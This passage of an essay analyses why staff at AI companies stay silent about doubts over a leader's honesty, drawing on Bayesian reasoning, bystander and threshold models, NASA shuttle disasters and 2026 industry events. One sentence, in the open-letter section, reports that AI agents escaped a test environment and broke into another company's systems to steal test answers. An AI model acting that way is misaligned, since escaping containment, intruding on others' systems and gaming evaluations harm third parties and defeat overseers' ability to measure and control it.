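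The model also works less well for people who believe the stakes are enormous. If the engineer thinks the chief executive's conduct could contribute to a catastrophe, B might be 1,000 rather than 100. It would then be worth telling even the loyal executive at a certainty of 0.3. Some people at AI companies do hold such beliefs, and by this reasoning they should speak up about far weaker suspicions than most employees would. If they don't, a likely reason is that the benefit would be spread across the whole world while the harm from speaking up would fall on the speaker alone. People rarely give a benefit to strangers its full weight against a loss to themselves.

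Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff*, examined a motive that is hard to express as a cost or benefit. Reporting a colleague serves fairness but can look like betrayal. Across their studies, people who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. Prompting participants to put fairness first also made them more willing to report than prompting them to put loyalty first. People who recalled reporting something explained it in terms of fairness, while those who recalled keeping quiet tended to mention loyalty.

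The experiments measured willingness, which is a poor guide to action, and the memories may include some justification after the fact. Still, the experiments suggest that the same person, with the same evidence and the same risks, can lean towards speech or silence depending on which value matters most to them at the time. Loyalty could be added to the formula by counting guilt as part of C and a clear conscience as part of B, but the formula would then fit any choice and no longer predict anything.

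Anger can make people speak even when the risk seems to outweigh the chance of being heard. Someone who has kept their doubts to themselves for a year may go to a director on the day the chief executive humiliates a friend, though the incident adds little to the evidence. A concern raised in anger comes sooner than it otherwise would, but the speaker may present it badly, and the recipient can more easily dismiss it as a grudge.

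Staying silent can also be harmful. In the data that Sherf and colleagues pooled, silence was much more closely related to burnout than voice was. If staying silent does the engineer 3 units of harm, and speaking would end that harm, the net harm of speaking falls from 8 to 5 and the threshold from 0.4 to 0.25. Resigning would also end the harm of staying silent.

Loyalty can also shift between a leader, a team and an organization's purpose. At a company whose staff joined to make AI safe, loyalty to that purpose may lead them to report a leader who neglects it. It may also keep them quiet if they believe the company would not survive the leader's departure and a less careful rival would take its place. Sutskever showed both effects within days, when he helped to remove Altman and then backed his return.

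## How doubts about a leader build up slowly and stay scattered

An engineer who must be 40% sure that the chief executive is dishonest before telling an independent director may take a long time to become that sure. The evidence usually comes as a series of small episodes, most of which have an explanation that a reasonable person would accept.

Toner described such a series in a 2024 interview. She complained that OpenAI's directors had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, though the company had presented it as a modest research preview, which could innocently explain why they weren't told. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said Altman could always offer "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this the four directors who dismissed him concluded they could not believe what he told them. Her account is one side of a bitter dispute. A careless but honest leader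 would also leave directors with a string of odd episodes and good excuses, so it takes many episodes to tell carelessness from dishonesty.

### Nine small incidents

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how slowly such a suspicion should grow. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an observer begins with a 5% suspicion that the leader is dishonest, which is odds of 1 to 19, and each incident is 1.5 times as likely if the leader is dishonest as if the leader is honest. Then

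odds after n incidents = (1 ÷ 19) × 1.5ⁿ

| Incidents seen | Suspicion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 7 | 47% |
| 9 | 67% |

The observer's suspicion passes 40% at the seventh incident. At one incident every two months, that takes 14 months, even though the observer was never timid. Reaching 40% also depends on remembering the earlier incidents. Someone who accepts each explanation, forgets the matter and meets the next incident with the original 5% suspicion will never get beyond 7%.

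Suppose three colleagues each see a different three of the nine incidents. Each is 15% suspicious, and none of them speaks up. Together, the nine incidents would justify a 67% suspicion, but nobody in the company is that suspicious.

Pooling evidence matters as much as courage, because courage could get one person to speak up but would not make the accusation more accurate. If people's suspicions match the evidence, about 85 of every 100 who accuse a leader when they are 15% sure of dishonesty will be accusing an honest one. Directors who received many such reports would soon stop taking them seriously. If pooled evidence raised suspicion to 67%, one accusation in three would still be wrong, but the directors would have good reason to investigate.

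The colleagues also have to tell each other what happened, not just share impressions. If each says only that they are slightly worried, all three may conclude that slight worry is the right response.

The example ignores the meetings at which nothing odd happened, which count in the leader's favour. Suppose a dishonest leader causes an odd episode in 30% of meetings and an honest leader in 20%, which keeps the ratio at 1.5. An observer who has seen nine odd meetings out of thirty should then put the probability of dishonesty at only 11%. The 67% figure is right only if those nine occasions were the only ones that tested the leader's honesty. People who compile a file on a leader are likely to write down the odd meetings and forget the ordinary ones, so the file can make the leader look more dishonest than the full record would.

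Conduct that an honest leader would almost never engage in is much better evidence. If an episode is ten times as likely under a dishonest leader as under an honest one, the first episode raises the probability that the leader is dishonest from 5% to 34%, and a second raises it to 84%.

### What keeps the evidence apart

Strong evidence of that kind often appears only when two people compare what they know. In the Musk lawsuit, Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said he had not been telling the truth (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Someone in her position who never checked with the lawyers would have heard only a routine statement, and the lawyers might not know that anyone had cited them. Neither would have evidence of a contradiction until they talked to each other.

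A leader who settles matters in private conversations may simply want to spare people embarrassment, and many good managers work that way. But people who speak to the leader separately rarely compare what they were told, so they may not notice if the leader gave them different accounts. In a meeting with both people present, the leader would have to give them the same account.

Separate teams have a similar effect. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's division of work keeps people from knowing what others know, even if nobody is hiding anything. At an AI company, testers might know that a team cut an evaluation short, while the policy staff know what the company promised a government about evaluations, so neither group would notice anything unusual.

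AI companies also have good reasons for secrecy, because rivals and foreign governments would like to steal their models and research. Rules that limit who may see a project protect it from theft, but they can also make an employee who asks how another team's safety review went seem to be prying. Directors are even further from the details. According to *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on her interview, Toner described Altman as the board's main source of information about the company. Sutskever's memo, which he put together from many small pieces, gave the independent directors another source.

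Comparing notes is also risky. Asking a colleague whether the chief executive has ever misled them reveals the asker's suspicion, and the colleague may repeat the question to the chief executive. People therefore tend to ask those they trust most, who are often on the same team and have seen the same incidents.

### When one incident counts three times

People who share rumours risk the opposite error from the three silent colleagues, because they can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose three colleagues tell an engineer that the chief executive misled a director, and all three heard it from the same person. An engineer who treats these as three separate incidents will raise their suspicion from 5% to 15%, when the evidence supports at most 7%. If the engineer hears about three real incidents three times each and counts nine, their suspicion reaches 67% when the evidence supports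 15%.

Retelling changes a story's details, which makes it hard to notice that two accounts describe the same event. One version might place a conversation in March and name a director, while another places it in spring and mentions "the board". A story can also return to the person who started it, who may take it as confirmation.

Even reports of separate incidents can seem like stronger evidence than they are if the people making them share a grievance. Researchers who think the company releases products too fast may all read an ambiguous remark by the chief executive as a lie. Their agreement then reflects their shared view of the company and is only weak evidence that the chief executive lied.

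The remedy is for each person to write down what they saw or heard themselves, with the date and who else was there, and to keep this separate from what others told them. This works best before they discuss the matter, since afterwards it is hard to tell their own memories from other people's. Systems that match separate reports about the same person also need these details to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

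### Gradual acceptance in the laboratory

Bayes' rule assumes that people judge each incident by a fixed standard. If conduct worsens slowly, the standard may slip too, and an observer may accept a tenth incident that they would have objected to if it had come first. The best-known experiments on this idea are in Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), but one of the two researchers no longer believes the result.

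In their first experiment, 76 people, most of them students, looked at pictures of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money in the jar. They could approve or reject each estimate. To approve one, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected. A computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was too far off. The experiment was meant to resemble the position of an auditor paid by the client.

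The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. In the last six rounds both groups saw identical estimates. Participants who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of these estimates, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump.

Three more experiments varied the design:

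| Experiment | People | How approvers earned money | Approved after slow rise | Approved after sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Share of approved estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentive | 73 | Share of approved estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentive | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

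The effect was smaller but still present when approval brought no money. In the third experiment, people in the slow group also decided faster, in 5.6 seconds compared with 7.4. When they then had to complete words from their first letters, they produced fewer words connected with wrongdoing, such as "fraud". Gino and Bazerman concluded that people in this group had partly failed to notice that anything was wrong.

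On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators account for the data in their joint papers, Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, and that the replication did not confirm the original result. He said he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He also wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had the raw data.

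Gino's other work is also in dispute. The blog Data Colada's *Clusterfake* series presented evidence of fraud in four other papers she co-wrote. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Gino denies any misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025).

The 2009 results therefore deserve very little weight, although people still cite them as proof that gradual wrongdoing goes unnoticed. Even if the replication had succeeded, the experiments would have been a weak guide to leadership concerns, because they measured whether people approved inflated estimates, not whether they reported anyone. People in the slow group may also have misjudged the jar. Someone who sees ten rounds of accurate estimates learns what $10 in pennies looks like, but ten rounds of rising estimates distort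 that sense. When participants in the second experiment later made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy, the slow group averaged $11.14 and the other group $10.23, so the groups differed partly in how much money they thought they saw.

Related experiments on whether people slide gradually into misconduct of their own have had conflicting results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by Welsh and colleagues, who found that people cheat more readily when the misdeeds are small and easy to justify. Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports four others that point to a sudden leap. Neither set tested how people judge someone else's conduct.

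### How NASA came to accept a damaged seal

The better evidence for gradual acceptance is historical. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the company's work.

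The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but engineers first found some after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Vaughan describes a sequence that began then and recurred for years. The engineers saw a sign of danger and formally recorded that the risk had risen. They studied the damage, found a cause they thought they understood, and calculated that the ring could survive worse. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The accepted damage then became part of what they considered normal when they judged the next case.

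Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people had assumed they broke them to keep to the schedule. In her account, a series of decisions, each reasonable by the standard of the last, led them to a launch that outsiders later found indefensible. She called this the normalization of deviance.

A company's conduct could drift in the same way. Suppose an AI company promises six-week safety reviews but cuts one to four weeks because a test finished early. The next review takes four weeks because the last one did, and the one after that takes three because a rival has released a product. Each cut is small and has a reason, so an employee who compares each review only with the one before may not notice that the company now spends half the time it originally promised.

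On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that cold weather would stop the O-rings from sealing properly. Managers replied that O-rings had also been damaged on a warm day. The discussion focused on the flights with damage, which showed no clear link with temperature. The presidential commission later looked at all the flights. O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 launches at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below. Including the undamaged flights revealed the danger of the cold, and NASA and Thiokol already had those records before the launch. People who remember only a leader's odd meetings also leave out the uneventful cases, but their omission exaggerates a danger instead of hiding one.

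The sociologist Charles Perrow thought Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power, since Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers the night before the launch, after NASA had challenged the advice not to launch. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, either. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo six months before the accident that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. But a few weeks later Thiokol told NASA it was safe to keep flying, so the company's official view did fit Vaughan's description.

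Researchers usually look for normalized deviance after a disaster. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found a similar history, in which foam had repeatedly fallen off the fuel tank. But organizations also accept many small departures from plan that never hurt anyone, and some of those decisions are right, so two accidents do not show how often the habit is dangerous.

The engineers Vaughan studied also had physical damage to measure, and they recorded it openly. Doubts about a leader's honesty lack such records, and nobody formally accepts a misleading answer to a director. Her work gives good reason to think that people can get used to warning signs, but less reason to think they get used to lies.

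### The benefit of the doubt

Many employees start with a suspicion of their leader below 5%, especially if they joined because they admired the founder. Someone who starts at 1% needs eleven incidents to pass 40%, while someone who starts at 5% needs seven. A person who also reads each incident generously will need more.

In 2013, the psychologists Abrams, Randsley de Moura and Travaglino found in experiments that people judged a leader of their own group less harshly for breaking the rules than they judged an ordinary member or another group's leader. They called this transgression credit. It plausibly extends to company founders, though the experiments did not test founders or the effect of believing that an organization is doing vital work.

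This leniency may not last once people decide that an act was immoral. In four studies, Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023, *On the Highway to Hell*) found that observers expect someone who has committed one immoral act to become more likely to behave immorally. An observer could therefore excuse a leader's conduct for a year and then quickly change their mind after one episode that has no good explanation.

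## How people wait for one another to speak first

Someone who has made up their mind about a leader usually checks what colleagues think before saying anything. If the colleagues are doing the same, a doubt shared by fifty people can stay unspoken longer than a doubt held by one.

### Believing oneself alone

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately share a doubt and each believes the others do not. Suppose a chief executive tells a staff meeting that a safety review went well. An engineer who doubts it looks around the room, sees calm faces and concludes that everyone else is satisfied. The engineer looks calm too, so the others draw the same conclusion.

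Psychologists have documented this error mostly outside the workplace. In a 1993 study at Princeton University, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students felt less comfortable with the drinking habits on campus than they thought the average student did. A group cannot be less comfortable than its own average, so many of the students must have misjudged how the others felt.

It is unclear how much silence at work comes from pluralistic ignorance, in which people underestimate how many others share their views. Most of the people who told Milliken and colleagues that they had held back a concern knew of coworkers who were just as uneasy about raising it. They may have underestimated how many coworkers agreed with them, but they did not think they were alone. Their concerns were mostly about everyday matters, which people discuss over lunch. Pluralistic ignorance is probably more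 likely with doubts about a leader's honesty, because even asking a coworker about them is risky. Directors can also underestimate how many of their fellow directors share their doubts.

### Leaving it to someone else

People may also keep quiet because they know that colleagues have the same information and feel that speaking up is no more their job than anyone else's. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, after research on why witnesses to an emergency fail to help when others are present.

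Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, tested for the bystander effect in organizations. They surveyed 132 employees of a Fortune 500 electronics company and their managers, and ran experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. In all three studies, people were less willing to raise a problem with those above them if they thought their colleagues also knew about it. According to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), this remained true after the researchers controlled for how safe people felt and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference. The effect therefore seems separate from judgements about safety and impact, which dominate research on voice.

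The survey alone could not establish cause and effect, since people who rarely talk to managers may assume that everyone already knows. The experiments deal with that problem, but the undergraduates were not risking a career and the working adults were responding to a scenario. None of the three studies covered doubts about the head of an organization.

Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where coworkers get on well with managers and so have easy access to them. At an AI company, a researcher who knows that a senior executive shares their doubts about the chief executive might well leave it to the executive to speak up. The executive, who works with the chief executive every day, might be hoping someone else will.

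Game theorists call a situation like this the volunteer's dilemma. Take the engineer from the earlier example, for whom telling an independent director was worth 20 on average and cost 8. Suppose the engineer is certain of the facts and one report is enough. If nobody else knows, speaking is clearly worthwhile. If colleagues know too, the engineer's report adds something only if all of them stay silent. When everyone reasons alike and nobody has agreed to go first, the outcome settles where each person is indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet:

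20 × (chance that nobody else speaks) = 8

The chance that nobody else speaks is then 0.4. If n people know and each stays silent with probability s, then sⁿ⁻¹ = 0.4, and the chance that all of them stay silent is sⁿ.

| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | 40% |

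A director is less likely to hear about a problem when a hundred people know about it than when only one does. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever one report is enough and speaking up has a personal downside.

Colleagues who pool scattered evidence about a leader become surer of the facts, but each also learns that the others are equally able to report them, which can lead everyone to wait for someone else to do it. The simplest solution is to agree, before the conversation ends, who will speak to whom and by when.

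The bystander effect also makes it harder to correct pluralistic ignorance. A staff survey showing that 60% of employees doubt the company's safety reviews would reassure people who thought they were alone, but they might also assume that the directors already know.

### Waiting for enough others

Some people will speak only after others have. Mark Granovetter, an American sociologist, described this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's speaking threshold is the number of others who must speak before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 speaks without waiting for anyone, while someone with a threshold of 30 waits until 30 others have spoken.

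In a hypothetical company of 100 staff, each person speaks up once a certain number of colleagues, their threshold, have done so. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 speaks first. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If the person with a threshold of 1 instead had a threshold of 2, they would wait for two others to speak first. The person with a threshold of 0 would still speak, but nobody would follow a single speaker, so one person would speak instead of 100. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference too small for a staff survey to detect. Granovetter, who used a riot as his example, remarked that newspapers would describe one crowd as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens with one troublemaker.

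In the same example, if any one of the 99 silent people speaks for a reason of their own, perhaps an accident or a personal quarrel, there are two speakers. The two people with a threshold of 2 then speak, and everyone else follows. Directors of the quiet company would have had almost no warning. Silence is therefore weak evidence that staff are content, and a sudden outburst does not mean that opinion has suddenly changed.

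The economist Timur Kuran applied similar reasoning to politics, most fully in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Kuran calls misstating one's views under social pressure "preference falsification". If many people do it, a government can look stable until shortly before it falls, as the communist governments of Eastern Europe did in 1989. Kuran also noted that after a regime falls, people have reason to claim that they opposed it all along. The same is likely after a chief executive falls, so later accounts of who doubted the leader, and since when, should be read with some scepticism.

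People can only count the speakers they can see. A confidential message to a director may be the best way to get a problem fixed, but it doesn't make anyone else more likely to speak. If staff see only their own team of ten, anyone who waits for ten or more others to speak first will never speak, whatever the rest of the company does. In practice, it also matters who has spoken, and one respected senior engineer may influence people more than ten new recruits.

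Researchers cannot observe thresholds directly. They usually infer them after an outburst, when thresholds can be found to explain almost any sequence of events. There is some direct evidence, however, that speaking up spreads. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* reports an experiment and a repeated survey of employees, in which people who saw a colleague speak up felt inspired and then spoke up more themselves. This is consistent with the bystander research, which found that people are less likely to raise a problem when they know a colleague has noticed it, because here the colleague had already spoken. Both findings come largely from everyday matters, though, where joining in carries little risk.

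### Why accusers wait for a second accuser

Granovetter's model does not explain why a reasonable person would have a threshold. *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) gives a reason in the context of sexual misconduct, where there is often no hard evidence and the authorities may not act on one person's word. It cites the case of Jerry Sandusky, an American football coach accused of abusing children. In 2008 the authorities told the first accuser that they needed more victims before they could charge Sandusky, and they did not arrest him until a second report came in 2010.

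In the model, a guilty person may harm one victim in each of two periods, and an innocent person may make an enemy in each period who is tempted to accuse them falsely. True and false accusers would gain equally from an arrest and face the same range of costs. The only difference is that true victims have more reason to expect another accuser, because guilty people tend to repeat their offences.

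If the authorities act only on two accusations, anyone who has not yet heard of another has a reason to wait. Someone who waits avoids making an accusation that may come to nothing, and can still come forward after hearing of another accuser. But going first also encourages people who would come forward only after someone else has. Lee and Suen prove that this encouragement matters more to people who think another accuser is likely to exist, so true victims go first more often than false accusers.

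Suppose that a true victim puts the chance of another victim at r, and that nobody minds whether the arrest comes sooner or later. The share a of true victims who go first then solves

ra² − (1 + r)a + r = 0

If true victims put the chance of another accuser at 0.6 (r = 0.6), 45% of them go first. If false accusers put that chance at 0.2, 17% of them go first. Even when there are two true victims, there is a 30% chance (0.55 × 0.55) that neither goes first and nothing happens.

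The same numbers show why people believe late reports less. Suppose a director initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader is guilty, and will act if that chance reaches 50%. Suppose also that an innocent leader is as likely to have an enemy as a guilty one is to have a victim.

| What the director has received | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|
| One prompt report | 34% |
| A prompt report, then a late one from someone who had waited | 57% |
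| Two prompt reports | 66% |

The late report still helps, and in this example it is enough to make the director act. It is weaker evidence than an early report because false accusers are more likely than true ones to wait until somebody else has taken the risk.

Directors should be careful about applying this discount to doubts about honesty. In Lee and Suen's model, victims know from the start that the accused is guilty. An employee who suspects a chief executive of misleading the board may have spent a year checking whether that was true, an honest reason for delay that the model leaves out. A long delay with dated notes from throughout the period is very different from one that ends the week after someone else complains.

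The advantage of true accusers also depends on Lee and Suen's assumption that the guilty offend repeatedly without thinking about the consequences. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, assume instead that potential abusers plan ahead. If the punishment is severe, an abuser avoids having several victims, so a true victim expects to be the only one, and several matching reports may mean very little. One remedy in their model is a milder punishment. By analogy, directors who could only dismiss a chief executive or do nothing might find reports harder to trust than directors who could also impose closer supervision. Habitual evasiveness seems to fit Lee and Suen's assumption better, since a leader who misleads people by habit will probably mislead many of them.

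### An open letter and a resignation in 2026

Two events in 2026 offer a rough test of these ideas. On 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

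Some signers saw the letter as a way out of pluralistic ignorance. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that people can coordinate once they see that the others also want to slow down. The format suited people with high thresholds, because the number of signatures was public and included 267 from people who did not give their names.

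The number of signatures is a weaker guide to what the signers thought. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed but said that the pace of development was not yet dangerous. Swante Scholz of Google signed out of worry that the company was making catastrophe more likely. Someone who shared Scholz's view could not tell from the total how many of the signers did.

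The timing does not look like a public cascade either. The list already had 1,134 signatures on the day it was published and, by Nolan's later count, more than 1,300 in early September. The organizers had probably collected most of the signatures in private. People may have influenced one another then, but the published list does not show when each person signed.

Signing did not require much courage either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic had itself called for a globally coordinated way to pause development on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who signs alongside the chief executive is not voicing a concern about leadership. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees came closer to doing so earlier in the year, when they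 signed a letter urging their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

News can also make hundreds of people more worried on the same day, without any of them waiting for the others. A week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the break-in when signing.

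Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic looks more like a cascade. Coxon had researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had signed the July letter. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

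Colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was right that staff believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade and said the company had no plan yet for making sure that superintelligence does what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

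These posts followed Coxon's and referred to it, as the threshold model would predict. The model also fits the much smaller response to similar earlier warnings. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February, warning in a post that the world was in peril. That post reached about 1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. A small difference in timing or circumstances may have determined which of the two resignations prompted others to speak.

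Other parts of the story fit less well. Hubinger and Marks had already signed the July letter under their own names, and the belief they confirmed was already public. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and in a 2022 survey the typical machine learning researcher had put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. The three people who publicly agreed with their colleague may have formed a short cascade, or they may have seen the same evidence and welcomed an occasion to say what they thought.

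The 100 million views reflect a different kind of cascade, among the public. Lichtenberg applies what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they meet it, and so repeat it. False claims can spread this way as easily as true ones, so Coxon's reach is not evidence that he was right. Lichtenberg also notes that public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, which gave Coxon a more receptive audience than Hinton had in 2023.

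Coxon, who spoke first, gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what the race would lead it to do. His colleagues were therefore supporting a warning about the whole industry, and their chief executive had already endorsed much of that warning by signing the July letter. Confirming that a chief executive had lied to the board would have been much riskier, and the people able to do so might have had far higher thresholds for speaking up.

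## How bad news is softened or stopped on its way up

An employee who decides to speak up usually tells a manager, and few managers can do anything about a chief executive. Each person who hears the concern then decides whether to pass it on, to whom and in what words, and some soften it or keep it to themselves. Even if it reaches someone with the power to act, that person may do nothing.

### The mum effect

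Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect, after "keeping mum". Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they wanted to rule out the obvious reasons for holding back, such as fear of punishment or an earlier quarrel with the recipient. Participants learned that another person in the study should phone home about either good or bad news. They were less likely to mention which kind it was when the news was bad.

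People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they will never meet the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

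Some reluctance to pass on bad news comes from kindness. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment with 309 people in which messengers were more reluctant to give bad news than good news, whether the recipient contacted them face to face, by text or by email. Their reluctance looked more like a private fear of upsetting the recipient than a wish to protect their own image. Promising not to punish messengers solves only part of the problem, because an executive may still soften a complaint to spare the feelings of a chief executive they like.

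Software projects are a good place to study the mum effect because they often fail and somebody has to report on their progress. Most of these reports come from the projects' own managers. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites a 2007 study in which more than 60% of the status reports examined were biased, generally towards optimism. In *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'*, Keil, Smith and colleagues (2004) observe that senior managers often take weeks or months, and sometimes years, to fully realise that a large project is in trouble.

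In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) used an experiment to test a model of people's reluctance to report bad news, both inside and outside the organization. In the model, which draws on whistleblowing research, people first judge whether someone ought to report the news, and then whether they should be the one to do it. The bystander effect can influence the second judgement.

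Small changes add up when a message passes through several people. Suppose a researcher at an AI company tells her manager there is a 60% chance that a safety test misses a serious fault. The manager, the manager's boss and an executive each cut the estimate by a quarter because they think the person below them is a little anxious. The chief executive hears 25%, though nobody has lied. A doubt about a leader's honesty is even easier to soften because it has no number attached. "He misled the board" can become "he was unclear with the board" and then "we have a communication problem".

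### The deaf effect

Managers can also be reluctant to hear bad news, and may ignore or overrule a clear warning. Researchers call this the deaf effect. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* discusses it as a possible reason organizations carry on with failing projects for so long.

Whether people heed a warning depends partly on who delivers it. *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation* describes a laboratory experiment in which people ignored bad news when reporting it was not part of the messenger's job, or when they did not find the messenger credible. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, found that decision makers who doubt the messenger and think failure unlikely tend to treat the warning as irrelevant. Decision makers are also more likely to ignore a warning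 if they overestimate their control over events or see their workplace as highly political.

Doubts about a chief executive meet nearly all of these conditions. Few companies make it anyone's job to report on the chief executive's honesty. A safety researcher may be credible about a test but not about a person's character. Directors of a fast-growing company have little reason to expect failure. The executives who know the chief executive best are often possible successors, so a suspicious director can see their warning as a bid for the job.

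These experiments put people in charge of imaginary projects, where listening had few consequences for them. Directors who accept a warning about a chief executive may have to find a replacement and face angry investors, so they have more reason to hope the warning is wrong.

### Leaders several levels up

Most advice on speaking up concerns the immediate boss. In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Linda Treviño (2010) also studied leaders further up, using 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational. They chose two manufacturing and two research units whose staff gave markedly different survey answers about speaking up. When interviewees explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own boss.

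According to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the study, people who held back from their immediate boss mentioned futility about 1.8 times as often as fear, usually because they thought the boss lacked the power to act. With higher leaders, they mentioned fear more often, and those who thought speaking up was futile believed the leader would not care. This fits the earlier suspicion that fear matters more when the concern is about someone powerful.

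Much of the fear was unrelated to anything the particular leader had done. People deferred to rank almost automatically, so a friendly vice-president could seem more dangerous than an equally friendly supervisor. Distant leaders also influenced staff through the policies they set and the stories people passed around about them. Interviewees even took formal arrangements such as hotlines and ombuds offices as a sign that speaking up must be risky, and one asked who paid the ombudsman's salary.

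The leader who mattered most was the plant director in the factories and the division head in research. Detert and Treviño suggest that staff look to whoever can settle the questions their work depends on. At an AI company, that may well be the chief executive, who decides when to release a model and which team gets computing power. If so, a good team leader could do little to make researchers feel safe criticizing the company's direction. The study covers only one company, though, and it records what people believed about speaking up, not how often they did it.

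### Columbia: a request that stopped at a manager's question

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 81 seconds into the flight, a large piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who saw the film the next day wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military could take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* (2003) traces three separate requests:

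- Bob Page, who chaired the group that examined the launch film, asked a shuttle programme manager, Wayne Hale.
- Bob White, a manager at a contractor, asked another NASA manager, Lambert Austin, because his engineers were worried.
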